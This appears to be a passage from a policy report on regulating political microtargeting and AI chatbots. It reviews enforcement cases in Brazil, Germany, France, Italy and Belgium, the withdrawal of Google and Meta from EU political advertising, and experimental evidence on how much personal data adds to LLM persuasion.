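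These disputes mostly concern content that opponents can see and report. A private exchange between a voter and a chatbot leaves no public trace, so the Brazilian record is weak evidence of whether courts can police personalised persuasion.

The court's heaviest penalty is removal from office. In the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), one of the court's judges promised that politicians who abused AI would lose their seats, and argued that its delegated power to write rules let it respond faster than a legislature could. The court had already used this penalty before generative AI. In October 2021 it removed Fernando Francischini, a state legislator, for falsely claiming in an election-day livestream that voting machines were rigged. Even this court took three years from the livestream to remove him, and by then most of his term was over.

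Giving one court all these powers is risky because the same judges decide how widely AI companies must stay silent on elections and whether the companies have complied. A mistaken rule could suppress a good deal of lawful political information within weeks. The TSE does have statutory authority to write campaign rules, whereas in Spain the Constitutional Court objected when a data agency filled in safeguards that Parliament had left out.

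The 2024 resolution also gave platforms 60 days to build the advertising repository, using a broad definition of political content that included bills and government proposals. Google responded by ending political advertising in Brazil from May 2024. Six months later, it decided to do the same in the EU.

### noyb's complaints against German parties

The German case began in April 2021, when the satirical programme ZDF Magazin Royale asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded how advertisers had targeted them on Facebook. After the federal election that September, noyb used the donated data to find individuals whom parties had targeted through Facebook's estimates of their political views.

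On 21 March 2023, NOYB filed complaints against six parties: the CDU, SPD, Greens, AfD, Die Linke and the small Ecological Democratic Party. The AfD told Euractiv that it had acted much as Facebook did when targeting users with advertisements, according to IAPP's *NOYB alleges German political parties 'microtargeted' voters on Facebook* (2023). That is a weak legal defence, because Facebook's practice may be unlawful too, but it does show how ordinary the parties thought these tools were.

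The complaint against Die Linke shows how long enforcement can take. According to noyb's case log, *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, the Berlin authority confirmed receipt in April 2023. noyb asked for an update in November 2024 and again that December, enclosing the European Data Protection Supervisor's new decision against the European Commission. The complaint was still undecided when Germany voted on 23 February 2025. noyb asked once more in March 2026 and logged the decision on 14 October 2026. The authority found a violation and issued a reprimand.

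*Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority's letters on Die Linke, the CDU, the SPD and the Greens are all dated 24 September 2026, three and a half years after the complaints and two days short of five years after the election. The authority imposed no fine or ban. A reprimand only records a breach formally.

noyb published only the first page of each letter, and those pages end where the authority begins to set out the facts. Other parties therefore cannot yet learn from them exactly which Facebook settings crossed the line. A spokesman for the authority did say that, besides the missing consent, the parties and Meta had not told users enough about how they used the data, Rochel reports.

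The AfD case is still open. The party disputed the authority's power to demand information, and in March 2026 the Berlin administrative court ordered it to answer. The AfD appealed, and so far it has not received even a reprimand.

Max Schrems regretted that the authority had not banned the practice but thought the cases might be "more about future compliance than fines", according to noyb. On the eve of the 2025 election, noyb found that parties were still microtargeting, some of them using interests as proxies for political views. An early decision might have made them more careful, but this case does not show whether it would have. The law has changed since 2021, and a similar campaign today would have to meet the new regulation's stricter conditions.

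### Sanctions in France, Italy and Belgium

Other European authorities have punished political uses of data, though these cases too had little to do with AI profiling. In January 2023 the French government emailed about 2.3 million public employees a message defending its pension reform, using addresses from a service that handled their pay documents. The data-protection authority, the CNIL, reprimanded the two ministries involved that November, seven months after the reform became law. In 2016 the CNIL had publicly warned the Socialist Party after a security flaw exposed the details, and therefore the political leanings, of tens of thousands of people applying to join it.

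Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the association that ran the Five Star Movement's online platform €50,000 in April 2019 for inadequate security. Members used the platform to vote on party matters. Two months later, the Garante fined Facebook €1 million over the Cambridge Analytica data. Only 57 Italians had installed Kogan's app, but it had exposed the data of about 214,000 through their friends.

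In the quickest decision, on one of the smallest cases, Belgium's data-protection authority fined a mayor €2,000 in May 2019. Before the October 2018 local elections, he had promoted himself to residents using email addresses that their architect had sent him about a planning matter. The case needed little investigation because the recipients knew who had written to them and where he had got their addresses. A voter whose chatbot has a hidden score in its instructions would not know who was trying to persuade them or where the data came from.

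### Why Google and Meta left political advertising in the EU

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the new regulation applied in full. According to Pulse-Z, it cited operational difficulties, legal uncertainty, and the lack of a reliable database of all the elections in 27 countries. A platform has to know that a municipal by-election is taking place before it can label an advertisement as concerning that election. Meta followed in July 2025 and objected to the targeting rules in its announcement.

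The European Commission maintains that the regulation permits political advertising and sets conditions for it. It published guidelines in October 2025, as the rules began to apply in full, and opened the pilot advertisement repository a year later, but neither step led the two companies to return.

Political advertising brought in little money compared with the maximum fines, which helps to explain the withdrawals. Pulse-Z estimates from the 2024 European Parliament elections that the withdrawals removed about €87 million a year in political advertising. Under the regulation, a company that breaches the transparency duties can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, whose revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, that is nearly $10 billion. A 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine would amount to an expected loss of almost $100 million, roughly what advertisers had been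 spending each year with both companies together. A regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum, and Meta had other reasons to dislike the rules, but compliance costs alone could make such a small line of business unattractive.

Pulse-Z also puts possible losses across Europe's advertising-technology industry at €900 million a year. That is ten times the lost political spending, so the figure must either include losses well beyond election advertising or rest on generous assumptions.

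The threat of large penalties thus changed behaviour within months, while the Berlin authority took years to reach its first decisions on the parties. But the threat also removed lawful advertisements. Parties lost the option of showing everyone in a city the same clearly labelled message on Facebook, as well as the option of sorting voters by ideology.

### What campaigns did instead

The German states of Berlin, Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania held elections in September 2026, about a year after Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) interviewed campaign staff from several parties in these states. They described a shift of effort rather than the collapse some had predicted.

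Die Linke in Saxony-Anhalt spent much more on events. The CDU in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania moved money into regional media, better content and its own digital channels. Others used stickers, or business cards with codes linking to the party's profiles. Martin Fuchs, an analyst of online campaigning, also saw more cinema advertising and counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election. New parties explain only some of that increase.

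Campaigners missed targeting by region, which had let a candidate reach people in a single constituency. Some also missed reaching people outside their supporters' online circles. Unpaid posts depend more on recommendation algorithms, which Dachwitz says reward populism. A campaign that gives up paid targeting may therefore still rely on a platform's use of personal data to find its audience.

The interviewees had a reason to say that their campaigns were coping, and Dachwitz deliberately did not approach the AfD. Krzysztof Izdebski of Poland's Batory Foundation is more pessimistic in Pulse-Z. He expects small parties and grassroots groups to suffer most, and notes that researchers have lost the platforms' data on political advertising. He also expects campaigns to persuade active users to spread their material, which is harder to monitor. The German interviews and his warning can both be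 right, because an established party can afford 40,000 posters more easily than a new tenants' group.

Neither source measures how much campaigning moved to chatbots. Parties do have an incentive to move it, because they can put a chatbot on their own websites without needing Meta to accept an ad.

### Delays and penalties compared

| Case | Authority | Vote | Decision and penalty | Time after the vote |
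|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Leave's overspending | UK Electoral Commission | June 2016 | July 2018, £61,000 | 2 years 1 month |
| Facebook and the harvested data | ICO | June 2016 referendum, for comparison | October 2018, £500,000 | 2 years 4 months |
| Emma's Diary data used for Labour | ICO | June 2017 | August 2018, £140,000 | 1 year 2 months |
| Belgian mayor's emails | Belgian data-protection authority | October 2018 | May 2019, €2,000 | 7 months |
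| Francischini's false claims | TSE | October 2018 | October 2021, loss of seat | 3 years |
| Four German parties' targeting | Berlin data-protection authority | September 2021 | September 2026, reprimands | 5 years |

None of these decisions came before the vote in question. Officials did not cause all of the delay. Wylie's account appeared almost two years after the referendum, and noyb filed its German complaints a year and a half after the election. Better access to campaign data would shorten that part of the delay, but not the three and a half years that the Berlin authority then needed.

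Courts and regulators can act before the vote. Brazilian courts were hearing deepfake cases during the 2026 campaign, and the TSE's rules let judges set a removal deadline of under 24 hours for falsehoods about the voting system that the court has already ruled on. Spain's data-protection authority inspected the supplier of the Socialist Party's targeting software days before the 2023 election, although it later closed that case. An authority can act faster when it only has to compare a video with an earlier ruling than when it has to reconstruct how an algorithm selected an audience. Acting quickly is also riskier, because a wrong removal order in the last week of a campaign, like an unlawful message, cannot be put right afterwards.

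The financial penalties were small for national campaigns. Suppose a party expects an unlawful profile to save it €30,000 in wasted contacts, and sees a one-in-five chance of a €50,000 fine. The expected fine is €10,000, so the party still expects to gain €20,000. At the same odds, the fine would have to reach €150,000 to remove the gain. A reprimand doesn't add to the expected fine, however likely it is. It may damage the party's reputation, but voters can react only if they hear of it before they vote.

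### What record would show that enforcement deters

The number of fines is a poor measure of how effective enforcement is. An authority may issue no fines because it has deterred violations or because it has never investigated them. Better evidence would show how common an unlawful practice was before and after a decision, using a source that does not depend on complaints.

To estimate the effect of an enforcement decision, an authority could inspect 50 randomly chosen campaigns before the decision and repeat the inspection at the next election. Suppose the number that score voters without a legal basis falls from 30 to 10, while in a neighbouring country with similar campaigns but no decision it falls from 30 to 26. The decision might then account for about 16 of the 20 campaigns that stopped, provided nothing else had changed in only one of the countries. Inspectors would also have to check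 whether the campaigns had stopped or had replaced a "political views" column with a proxy, such as favourite bands.

Researchers can't easily run this test on Facebook in Germany. Meta stopped selling political advertisements there almost a year before the Berlin decisions, so if parties no longer target voters that way in 2029, the reprimands will not be the reason. Researchers would have to study practices still open to the parties, such as scoring people on their own contact lists or supplying profiles to their chatbots.

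The 2021 browser extension suggests a way to investigate chatbots. Volunteers with different political views could record their conversations with the same party's bot, while researchers tested it with scripted users who differed only in what the party already knew about them. If the bot answered those scripted users differently, an authority would have grounds to demand its instructions and data. The authority could do so during the campaign, when a decision could still be useful to voters.

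## How much personal data adds to a persuasive message

A party barred from keeping files on voters' opinions can still write to voters and run a chatbot, so it loses only what the files would have added. In most experiments, personal data made messages only slightly more persuasive, and the effect was often too small to distinguish from zero. But researchers have mostly tested short profiles, and they have not measured how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by adapting to what people say. These experiments also don't test what profiling adds when it is used to choose an audience or contact people repeatedly.

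### Written messages

In 2023, Tappin and colleagues tested messages in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked better on particular demographic groups, according to *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues). Language models later made it possible to write a new message for each reader, but the first results were mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found little gain from customized messages. Across four studies, Matz and colleagues found a gain from customizing messages to psychological profiles, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025).

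Meguellati and colleagues compared advertisements written by a model with ones written by human experts in an experiment with 400 people. Both sets were tailored to readers with particular personality traits. Participants preferred the model's version 51.1 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. A campaign can therefore get expert-level tailoring cheaply, but the experiment doesn't show that tailoring helps, because it didn't compare tailored advertisements with untailored ones.

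In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested how much personal data adds to a persuasive message, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then argued against the position of everyone outside the control groups. One group read a generic message. Another read a message that GPT-4 had written using demographic and political facts the reader had just supplied. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

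The messages and conversations moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except for one style of conversation on immigration. Tailored messages did about as well as generic ones, although the researchers had predicted that tailored messages would do better. The experiments could reliably detect differences above roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so they are good evidence against a large gain from tailoring, but they could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

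An analysis of the texts suggests the gain was small because GPT-4 mostly used the personal data to present the same case differently. The tailored messages differed clearly from the generic ones in wording, but when a model summarized each message in one sentence, the core arguments overlapped heavily. For Elena, that might mean a rent-freeze message that mentions tenants in their forties but gives the same reasons everyone else gets.

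In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalized appeals with real money because survey answers have no financial consequences. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person read six short appeals for cancer charities and could donate a ten-cent bonus. The appeals were generic, matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or written for a different kind of person. There was a penalty for false personalization in the first experiment and a gain from correct personalization in the second.

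The penalty for wrongly tailored messages matters to a party that has to guess voters' opinions. Suppose a correctly tailored message does 0.5 percentage points better than a generic one, and a wrongly tailored message does 0.5 points worse. If 77 per cent of the party's guesses are right, tailoring gains 0.77 × 0.5 − 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.27 points on average. If only 27 per cent are right, as can happen when few voters hold the opinion in question, tailoring loses 0.23 points on average. Experiments in which participants describe themselves therefore probably overstate what a campaign could gain from inferred opinions.

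In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three models adapt advertisements to four demographic groups, then ran them on Meta's platforms. The models changed the tone, added themes relevant to the group, or emphasized different parts of the source material. None of these changes significantly increased engagement over non-personalized advertisements, and some reduced it for some groups. The researchers also surveyed people on how appealing the advertisements were, and the answers could differ from what users did on the platform. This is a reason for caution about studies that only ask readers to rate a message.

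Engagement is a weak measure of persuasion, since someone can click on an advertisement and disagree with it, or be persuaded without clicking. The models also wrote for groups rather than individuals. Meta's system responded to personalized wording, which could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8 per cent without any targeting instruction from the advertiser. This matters for the law because an advertiser with no personal data could still get a little targeting.

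### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

The most cited evidence for personalization comes from a debating experiment that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people and recorded each person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. They then argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes and rated the proposition again.

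The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, with or without the six facts. When GPT-4 had the facts, it was instructed to use them "astutely" to find more convincing arguments.

The headline result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent. The comparison group had debated a human without data. From an even chance, this raises the odds from 1 to 1.812 and the probability from 50 per cent to 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or about 64 per cent. The other opponents can go on the same scale:

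| Opponent | Change in odds, against a human without data | 95% interval | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

A 95 per cent interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the experiment has not shown a difference.

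The 81.2 per cent figure reflects two changes, because GPT-4 replaced the human and also received the personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their effect. The odds ratio relative to a human was 1.812 with the data and 1.219 without them. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.487, so the data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

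The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In September, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the result in *Author Correction* to an increase of 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent and a P value of 0.07. If the personal data had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5 per cent. Salvi and colleagues now say the comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage over GPT-4 without personal data. The 81.2 per cent figure still stands, but it does not measure the effect of personalization.

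Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. In their estimates, having the data seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive and humans slightly less so. But based on the published intervals, the difference between these effects is on the edge of statistical significance, so it is only weak support for the conclusion.

The debate format also affects how well the results apply to political campaigns. Except when GPT-4 had personal data, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because they had spent ten minutes looking for reasons to support it. An opponent had to overcome that tendency to persuade anyone. Few voters contacted by a party's chatbot about a rent freeze would have prepared a case against it beforehand.

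### Chatbots in three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish election. They note that the effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements.

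The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. In the United States, stated support for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points higher among people whose chatbot favoured her than among those whose chatbot favoured Donald Trump. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot alone increased her support by 2.1 points from before to after the conversation.

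In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues also tested one version of the chatbot without facts and another without personalization. Neither differed significantly from the standard chatbot in its effect on stated first-round vote choice. This is only weak evidence that personal data add little. The standard chatbot's 9.5-point effect for Trzaskowski had an interval of 4.5 to 14.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial gain from personalization. It also detected no loss from removing facts, whereas in Canada avoiding facts cut the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect from 7.2 to 2.5 points, although the pro-Carney chatbot showed no significant loss.

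The result for turnout was different. The standard chatbot made Trzaskowski's supporters say they were 4.4 points more likely to vote. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points weaker, which eliminated it. This is some of the better evidence that personalization can matter for mobilizing supporters, rather than for changing minds. However, the standard chatbot did not make Nawrocki's supporters say they were more likely to vote, so there was no gain for personalization to explain. Someone should repeat the test before campaigns or regulators rely on the result.

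Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effects (Nature Asia, 2025).

### The largest test of personalization

The most precise estimate comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in Britain, in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Across three ways of using personal data, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so personalization did help, but no single method in any of the three studies added more than 1 percentage point.

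Chatbots without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 percentage points, and the simplest chatbot, told only to be as persuasive as possible, moved it by 8.34 points. Personal data added about a twentieth of either figure.

Other changes to the chatbots did more:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 pp |
| Adding a reward model to leading companies' models | 0.63 pp |
| Training with ten times as much computing power (fitted trend) | 1.59 pp |
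| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 pp |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

A reward model is a second model that scores several draft replies and picks the one it predicts will persuade best. Using one raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some open models of this kind can run on a laptop.

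Instructing the model to use facts added more than five times as much persuasive effect as personal data did. A campaign can write that instruction in one sentence, and data-protection law does not cover it. GPT-4o's gain between versions is an even harder problem for regulators, because a campaign could have gained eight times as much just by accepting a software update as it would lose by deleting its profiles.

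A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift. If a gain of 0.43 percentage points from personal data faded at the same rate, it would be less than 0.2 points after a month.

### Facts, and which facts

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. On that estimate, personal data added about as much as one or two extra claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Two techniques from psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were less persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade. Moral reframing presents an issue in moral terms, and in deep canvassing a canvasser draws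 out a voter's own experiences.

Claim counts are only correlated with persuasion, because strategies that produce more facts also differ in other ways. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested causation more directly by removing one element at a time. They recruited American adults who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or instructing the model to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference.

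When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and belief in the theory fell by only 3.8 points. The model still had information about which theory the person believed, but that information was of little use without evidence to answer it.

More facts do not always make a message more persuasive, though. In another version the model kept its replies short, which halved the number of words and cut claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. The short conversations did slightly better, by 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.9. That interval excludes the loss of about 2.5 points that would be expected at 0.30 points a claim. The two experiments covered different subjects and counted claims differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may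 matter more than the amount.

Personal information might help a persuader choose the right fact, because that choice depends on knowing why someone disagrees. Elena might oppose a rent freeze because she fears her landlord would stop repairing the building. Evidence on repairs might address that fear, but a statistic about rents would not. Her age, the magazines she reads and her likely vote would hardly reveal her objection, so the easiest way to learn it is to ask her.

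A second experiment by Costello and colleagues, this time with GPT-5.2, tested whether conversation was necessary. A dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. After adjustment for starting beliefs and the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 per cent). But the model tailored even the single message to the belief that the participant had described. The experiments, which had 2,193 participants in total, never compared a tailored argument with a generic one.

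The experiment on conspiracy theories is limited evidence about elections. A model arguing that the moon landings happened can cite plenty of true evidence, whereas reasonable people can disagree about rent freezes even when they see the same evidence. The experiment could also detect only large losses, of about 6 or 7 points, from removing most ingredients. Still, its result on facts agrees with the British experiments and with part of the Canadian one.

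### Why the debate and the British experiments seem to disagree

The British figure of 0.43 percentage points compares a chatbot that has personal data with one that doesn't. The same comparison in the debates gives an increase of 48.7 per cent, which is not statistically significant. The 81.2 per cent increase from the debates comes from a different comparison, which explains most of its apparent conflict with the British figure.

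The two figures still measure different outcomes, since one describes the odds of a higher rating and the other an average shift in opinion. To compare them roughly, suppose that final opinions, after adjusting for people's initial opinions, follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. An average shift of 0.43 points then raises the odds of a higher rating by about 5 per cent, and a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds corresponds to a shift of about 3.3 points. The two best estimates therefore differ about eightfold.

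But the debate estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, which is consistent with a true increase of 5 per cent. Only 150 people debated GPT-4 with data and another 150 debated it without. With groups of that size and the same standard deviation, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. To have the same chance of detecting the British effect of 0.43 points, researchers would need about 19,000 people in each group, so the debates were too small to find an effect of that size.

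Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If only large differences can reach statistical significance, many of the significant results that get published will be large partly by luck. The original version of the debate result barely passed the threshold, and findings like that often shrink when the experiment is repeated with more people.

The format may also account for some real difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, choosing an argument that suits the listener could matter a good deal. The choice matters less when a chatbot can make 25 claims, since one of them will probably suit. If this is right, personal data should help most in short exchanges, such as campaign text messages. The donation experiments give this some support, since their appeals were short social media posts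 and correct personalization helped in the second experiment. But neither experiment compared short appeals with long ones.

In the debates, GPT-4 had six demographic and political facts about each person, while the British chatbots had people's own explanations of their views. The debates still produced the larger estimate, so richer data cannot explain the difference.

The British estimate is the better guide for a chatbot that can talk at length, because it comes from a far larger sample and the effect was of similar size across methods and studies. The debate results don't rule out an effect of several points in very short exchanges, and nobody has yet run an experiment large enough to determine whether there is one.

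### What a chatbot learns without a profile

In the conversation experiments, the chatbots without a profile could still adapt to what people typed. Once Elena has complained about her rent, a profile listing "46, tenant, probably favours a rent freeze" adds little beyond her age. The 0.43 pp is therefore the value of extra data to a chatbot that is already adapting, which may be much smaller than the value of all tailoring.

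Such a small figure could mean that tailoring works but the conversation already supplies most of what the chatbot needs. It could also mean that tailoring hardly works, because people respond in much the same way to a good argument whatever their age or party. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues favour the second explanation, since a generic message, written without any information about its reader, did about as well as a tailored one. Among people who started with similar opinions, the differences between the approaches were also generally not significant. But the facts GPT-4 received in that study were demographic and political, so it is weak evidence about tailoring to someone's own reasons. Personalization did help in the second donation experiment, which is evidence that tailoring can work.

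Comparing conversations with fixed messages does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because a conversation also lasts longer and contains more claims. In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9, while conversations with the same models moved it about 3 to 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some of the difference must come from the additional information, but the experiment cannot show how much.

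If the conversation supplies the information a profile would have, banning profiles leaves a chatbot nearly as able to tailor its messages, and only rules about the conversation itself could reduce that ability. If tailoring hardly works, neither kind of rule would weaken persuasion much, and what a chatbot can learn about users as they talk is less of a concern. Either way, regulators can expect little benefit from removing a short profile from a long conversation.

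### An experiment to separate profiles from adaptation

To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need to vary both the profile and the chatbot's ability to use what people say. That makes four groups, plus a control group without persuasion. The numbers here are invented to show how the results would work:

| | Chatbot cannot use the person's replies | Chatbot can use them |
|---|---|---|
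| **No profile** | 6.0 pp | 8.5 pp |
| **Profile** | 6.8 pp | 8.9 pp |

In this example, the profile adds 0.8 percentage points when the chatbot cannot use the replies and 0.4 points when it can. Adapting to replies without a profile adds 2.5 points, and using both adds 2.9. The British comparison corresponds to the right-hand column, so here it would measure 0.4 of those 2.9 points, or about a seventh. A ban on profiles would reduce a chatbot's effect from 8.9 to 8.5 points and a fixed message's effect from 6.8 to 6.0.

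It is hard to stop a chatbot from adapting without changing anything else. One method is to give each person in the groups without adaptation replies that the chatbot had already written for somebody else, on the same issue and with a similar starting opinion. The number of turns, the length and the number of claims would then match those in the adaptive conversations. For the group with a profile but no adaptation, the replies would have to come from a conversation with someone whose profile was nearly the same.

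Replayed replies would sometimes ignore a direct question, and people might find the chatbot rude or broken. The researchers would then mistake the effect of irritation for the effect of removing tailoring. To reduce this problem, they could have the chatbot neutrally acknowledge each message in one sentence before continuing with the prepared argument. They could also ask people afterwards whether the conversation made sense, and check whether the results held among those who said it did.

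A fifth group could receive arguments based on someone else's profile. Campaigns often guess wrong, and this group would show whether those mistakes cancel out the gains from personalization, as the donation experiment suggests they might.

The other obstacle is the sample size needed. At the standard deviation used above, detecting a profile effect of about 0.4 pp takes roughly 20,000 people per group. Showing that a profile adds less when the chatbot can read the person's replies (0.4 pp) than when it can't (0.8 pp) would take about 44,000 people in each of four groups. That is about 176,000 in total, more than twice as many as in all the British experiments together.

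A test with a richer profile would be more useful and possibly cheaper. None of these experiments gave the persuader a year of someone's browsing history or months of their conversations with an assistant, the kind of data that people who worry about manipulation have in mind. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain information might work better than the facts they used. If such a profile added 2 percentage points, about 900 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect.

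## What profiling adds through choice of audience and repeated contact

A profile may help a campaign more in deciding whom to contact, when and how often than in wording its messages. Using a profile to word messages added 0.43 percentage points in the British experiments. If voters differ a lot in how easily they change their minds, choosing the right ones to contact could add several times as much. But no experiment has measured that gain for a campaign chatbot, and so few voters reply to such chatbots that a campaign may have little choice about whom it talks to.

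### An invented campaign with 100,000 conversations

Suppose Elena's party can afford 100,000 conversations about the rent freeze. In this invented example, half the electorate would move 12 points towards the party's position after a conversation, and the other half would move 4. If the party picked people at random, the average shift would be 8 points. If it could pick only from the more responsive half, the average would be 12.

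A real profile misclassifies some people. If 70 per cent of the people it selects belong to the responsive half, the average is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 points.

The party could also do without data on individuals and use public statistics to find neighbourhoods with many rented flats. Suppose 60 per cent of the people there belong to the responsive half:

| How the party chooses | Share from the responsive half | Average movement | Gain over random choice |
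|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 8.0 points | none |
| By neighbourhood statistics | 60% | 8.8 points | 0.8 |
| By individual profile | 70% | 9.6 points | 1.6 |
| Perfectly | 100% | 12.0 points | 4.0 |

Choosing the audience by profile adds 1.6 points, almost four times the gain from using personal data to tailor the wording in Britain. A ban on political profiling would remove all of that gain if the party went back to choosing its audience at random, but only half if it used neighbourhood statistics. In the second case, the campaign's average persuasive effect would fall from 9.6 to 8.8 points, a loss of about 8 per cent.

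The gain is the increase in the share of responsive people multiplied by the difference in how far the two halves move, here 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. If the halves moved 9 and 7 points instead of 12 and 4, the same profile would add only 0.4 points, about as much as tailored wording does.

*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that when an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans in an experiment to argue about politics, the results depended on the topic and on the participants' characteristics. This gives some support to the premise of audience selection, that people differ in how they respond to persuasion, but it does not show how large the differences are or whether a campaign could predict them.

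Predicting who will respond to persuasion is a different task from predicting how someone votes. Elena may be likely to vote Green and still not change her mind about rents. To learn who responds, the party would have to talk to a random sample of people, measure how far their opinions moved, and train a model on the results. The party might then call the model's output a "responsiveness score" and deny that it had recorded anyone's opinion. The Austrian courts rejected a similar argument about interest in parties' advertising, so this one would probably fail too.

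### Turning out supporters

A profile helps a party more when it wants its supporters to vote than when it wants to change minds. Suppose a reminder makes people 2 percentage points more likely to vote, and two parties have equal support. If one party sends reminders to 100,000 people chosen at random, 2,000 more people vote, 1,000 for each side, and the party gains no advantage.

If 70 per cent of the people on a party's list are its own supporters, the reminders produce 1,400 extra votes for it and 600 against, a net gain of 800. Sending them to neighbourhoods where 60 per cent support it would give a net gain of 400. The whole benefit comes from choosing the audience, which depends on knowing which party each person favours, and Article 9 protects that information. Under a ban, the party would lose half its gain if it targeted neighbourhoods instead, and all of it if it had no neighbourhood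 statistics. It could still remind its own members, whose data the GDPR lets it keep.

### What a conversation costs

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They argue that experiments on AI have mostly measured acceptance, because the participants have already agreed to pay attention.

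The second step consisted of two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, people either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both presented the case for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of the rise remained five weeks later. The second experiment covered three issues, and a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

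Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to start a conversation outside the experiments. They assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so that 20 conversations would persuade one person:

| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
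| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

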